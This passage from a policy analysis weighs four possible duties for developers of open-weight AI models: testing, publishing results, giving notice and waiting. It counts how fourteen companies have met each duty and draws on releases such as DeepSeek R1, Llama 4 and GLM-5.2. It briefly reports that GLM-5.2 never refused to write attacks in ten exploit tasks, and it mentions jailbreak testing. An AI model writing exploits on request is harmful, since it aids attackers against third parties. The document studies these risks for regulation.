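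How much a waiting period would hurt developers depends on its length. Moonshot held back K3's weights for 11 days and Mistral held back Large 4's for about three weeks, so both companies evidently considered short waits acceptable. A month would hurt more. K3 was Moonshot's newest open-weight model for only about 100 days before K3.1 Pro replaced it, so an extra 30-day wait would have used up almost a third of that time.

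Oktenli also argues that a government test of the original model could become obsolete within days, as people fine-tune the weights or connect them to new tools. This is a good objection to testing only the unmodified model. A worst-case fine-tuning test addresses much of the problem, because the tester makes the dangerous modifications first. Oktenli would rather test high-risk systems as companies deploy them. That would help with a hospital's or a bank's system, but a criminal running a model privately would not submit it for testing.

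### Four possible duties

A mandate could require developers to test, publish results, give notice or delay release, and the record differs for each. The fourteen developers counted here are Meta, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM, the Allen Institute, Thinking Machines, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.AI and MiniMax.

| Duty | Standard used for the count | Developers that met it at least once |
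|---|---|---|
| Test | Reported testing a dangerous ability before publishing the weights | 6: Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot, OpenAI, Thinking Machines |
| Publish results | Gave scores from such a test by the time the weights came out | 5: Google, Meta, Mistral, Moonshot, OpenAI |
| Give notice | Announced the model or opened it to outsiders before publishing the weights | 5: Mistral, Moonshot, OpenAI, Thinking Machines, Z.AI |
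| Wait | Made publication depend on finishing safety work | 3: OpenAI, Thinking Machines, Z.AI |

These counts are generous, because a developer needs only one qualifying release to be counted. Google published fewer results for Gemma 3 than for Gemma 2, and Meta published much less about Llama 4 than about Llama 3.1. Only OpenAI and Thinking Machines have reported a worst-case fine-tuning test.

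Of the eight developers that don't meet the testing standard, Microsoft, NVIDIA, IBM, the Allen Institute and Alibaba mainly reported tests for harmful content. Z.AI finished safety evaluations of GLM-5.3 before publishing the weights, but it is unclear whether they covered dangerous abilities. DeepSeek and MiniMax are not known to have completed a safety test of any open-weight model before releasing it, though either may have tested privately.

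#### A duty to test

DeepSeek published R1's weights in January 2025 and did at least some of its safety evaluation afterwards. A duty to test would have made the company look for R1's weaknesses before releasing the weights, including how easily jailbreaks could make it produce dangerous content.

A testing mandate probably wouldn't have stopped the release of R1. DeepSeek rated R1's built-in safety about the same as GPT-4o's, and a duty to test has no effect on a release unless someone also decides what counts as failure. The law would also have had to be Chinese or cover foreign developers. Even under the European threshold for compulsory testing, which was not yet in force, R1's base model would have been exempt, because it was trained with about a third of the computing required.

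#### A duty to publish results

Özcan and colleagues point out that Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework when it released the models in April 2025. The framework didn't commit Meta to publishing one.

If Meta had followed the framework, it had already done the assessment, so publishing it would have taken little extra work. Outsiders could have seen which risk level Meta assigned to the models and why. But if Meta had published it on release day, nobody could have used it to object before the weights were public. A weak rule might also have changed nothing, because Meta could have pointed to the paragraph or so on weapons and on hacking in its model card.

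#### A duty to give notice

Z.AI published GLM-5.2's weights on 16 June 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later. If Z.AI had given CAISI the weights about a month before release, the results could have been ready by the release date. Defenders would then have known from the first day that the model never refused to write attacks in CAISI's ten exploit tasks, which didn't state a malicious purpose.

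Early notice is useful only if someone has the staff and computing power to act on it. Just Security's August article describes CAISI as underfunded and estimates that $60 million a year would pay for a robust operation, including regular tests of Chinese models. Testers can also do less with a public announcement than with early access to the weights. Moonshot gave 11 days' notice of K3's release, but the British and American testers could run only some of their hacking tests.

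#### A duty to wait

Mistral kept training Large 4 during its October 2026 preview, while outside specialists were testing it. A mandatory wait between the end of training and release would have given the specialists time to examine the version that people downloaded. Mistral is a French company, so European regulators could have enforced such a rule.

The wait would probably not have prevented much misuse, because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was already available and scored higher than Large 4 on Artificial Analysis's index of hacking ability. The wait would also have delayed businesses that wanted to run Large 4 themselves. Extra time would have been more useful for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored higher than V4.1 Flash on the same index and reached the public 12 or 13 days after its launch.
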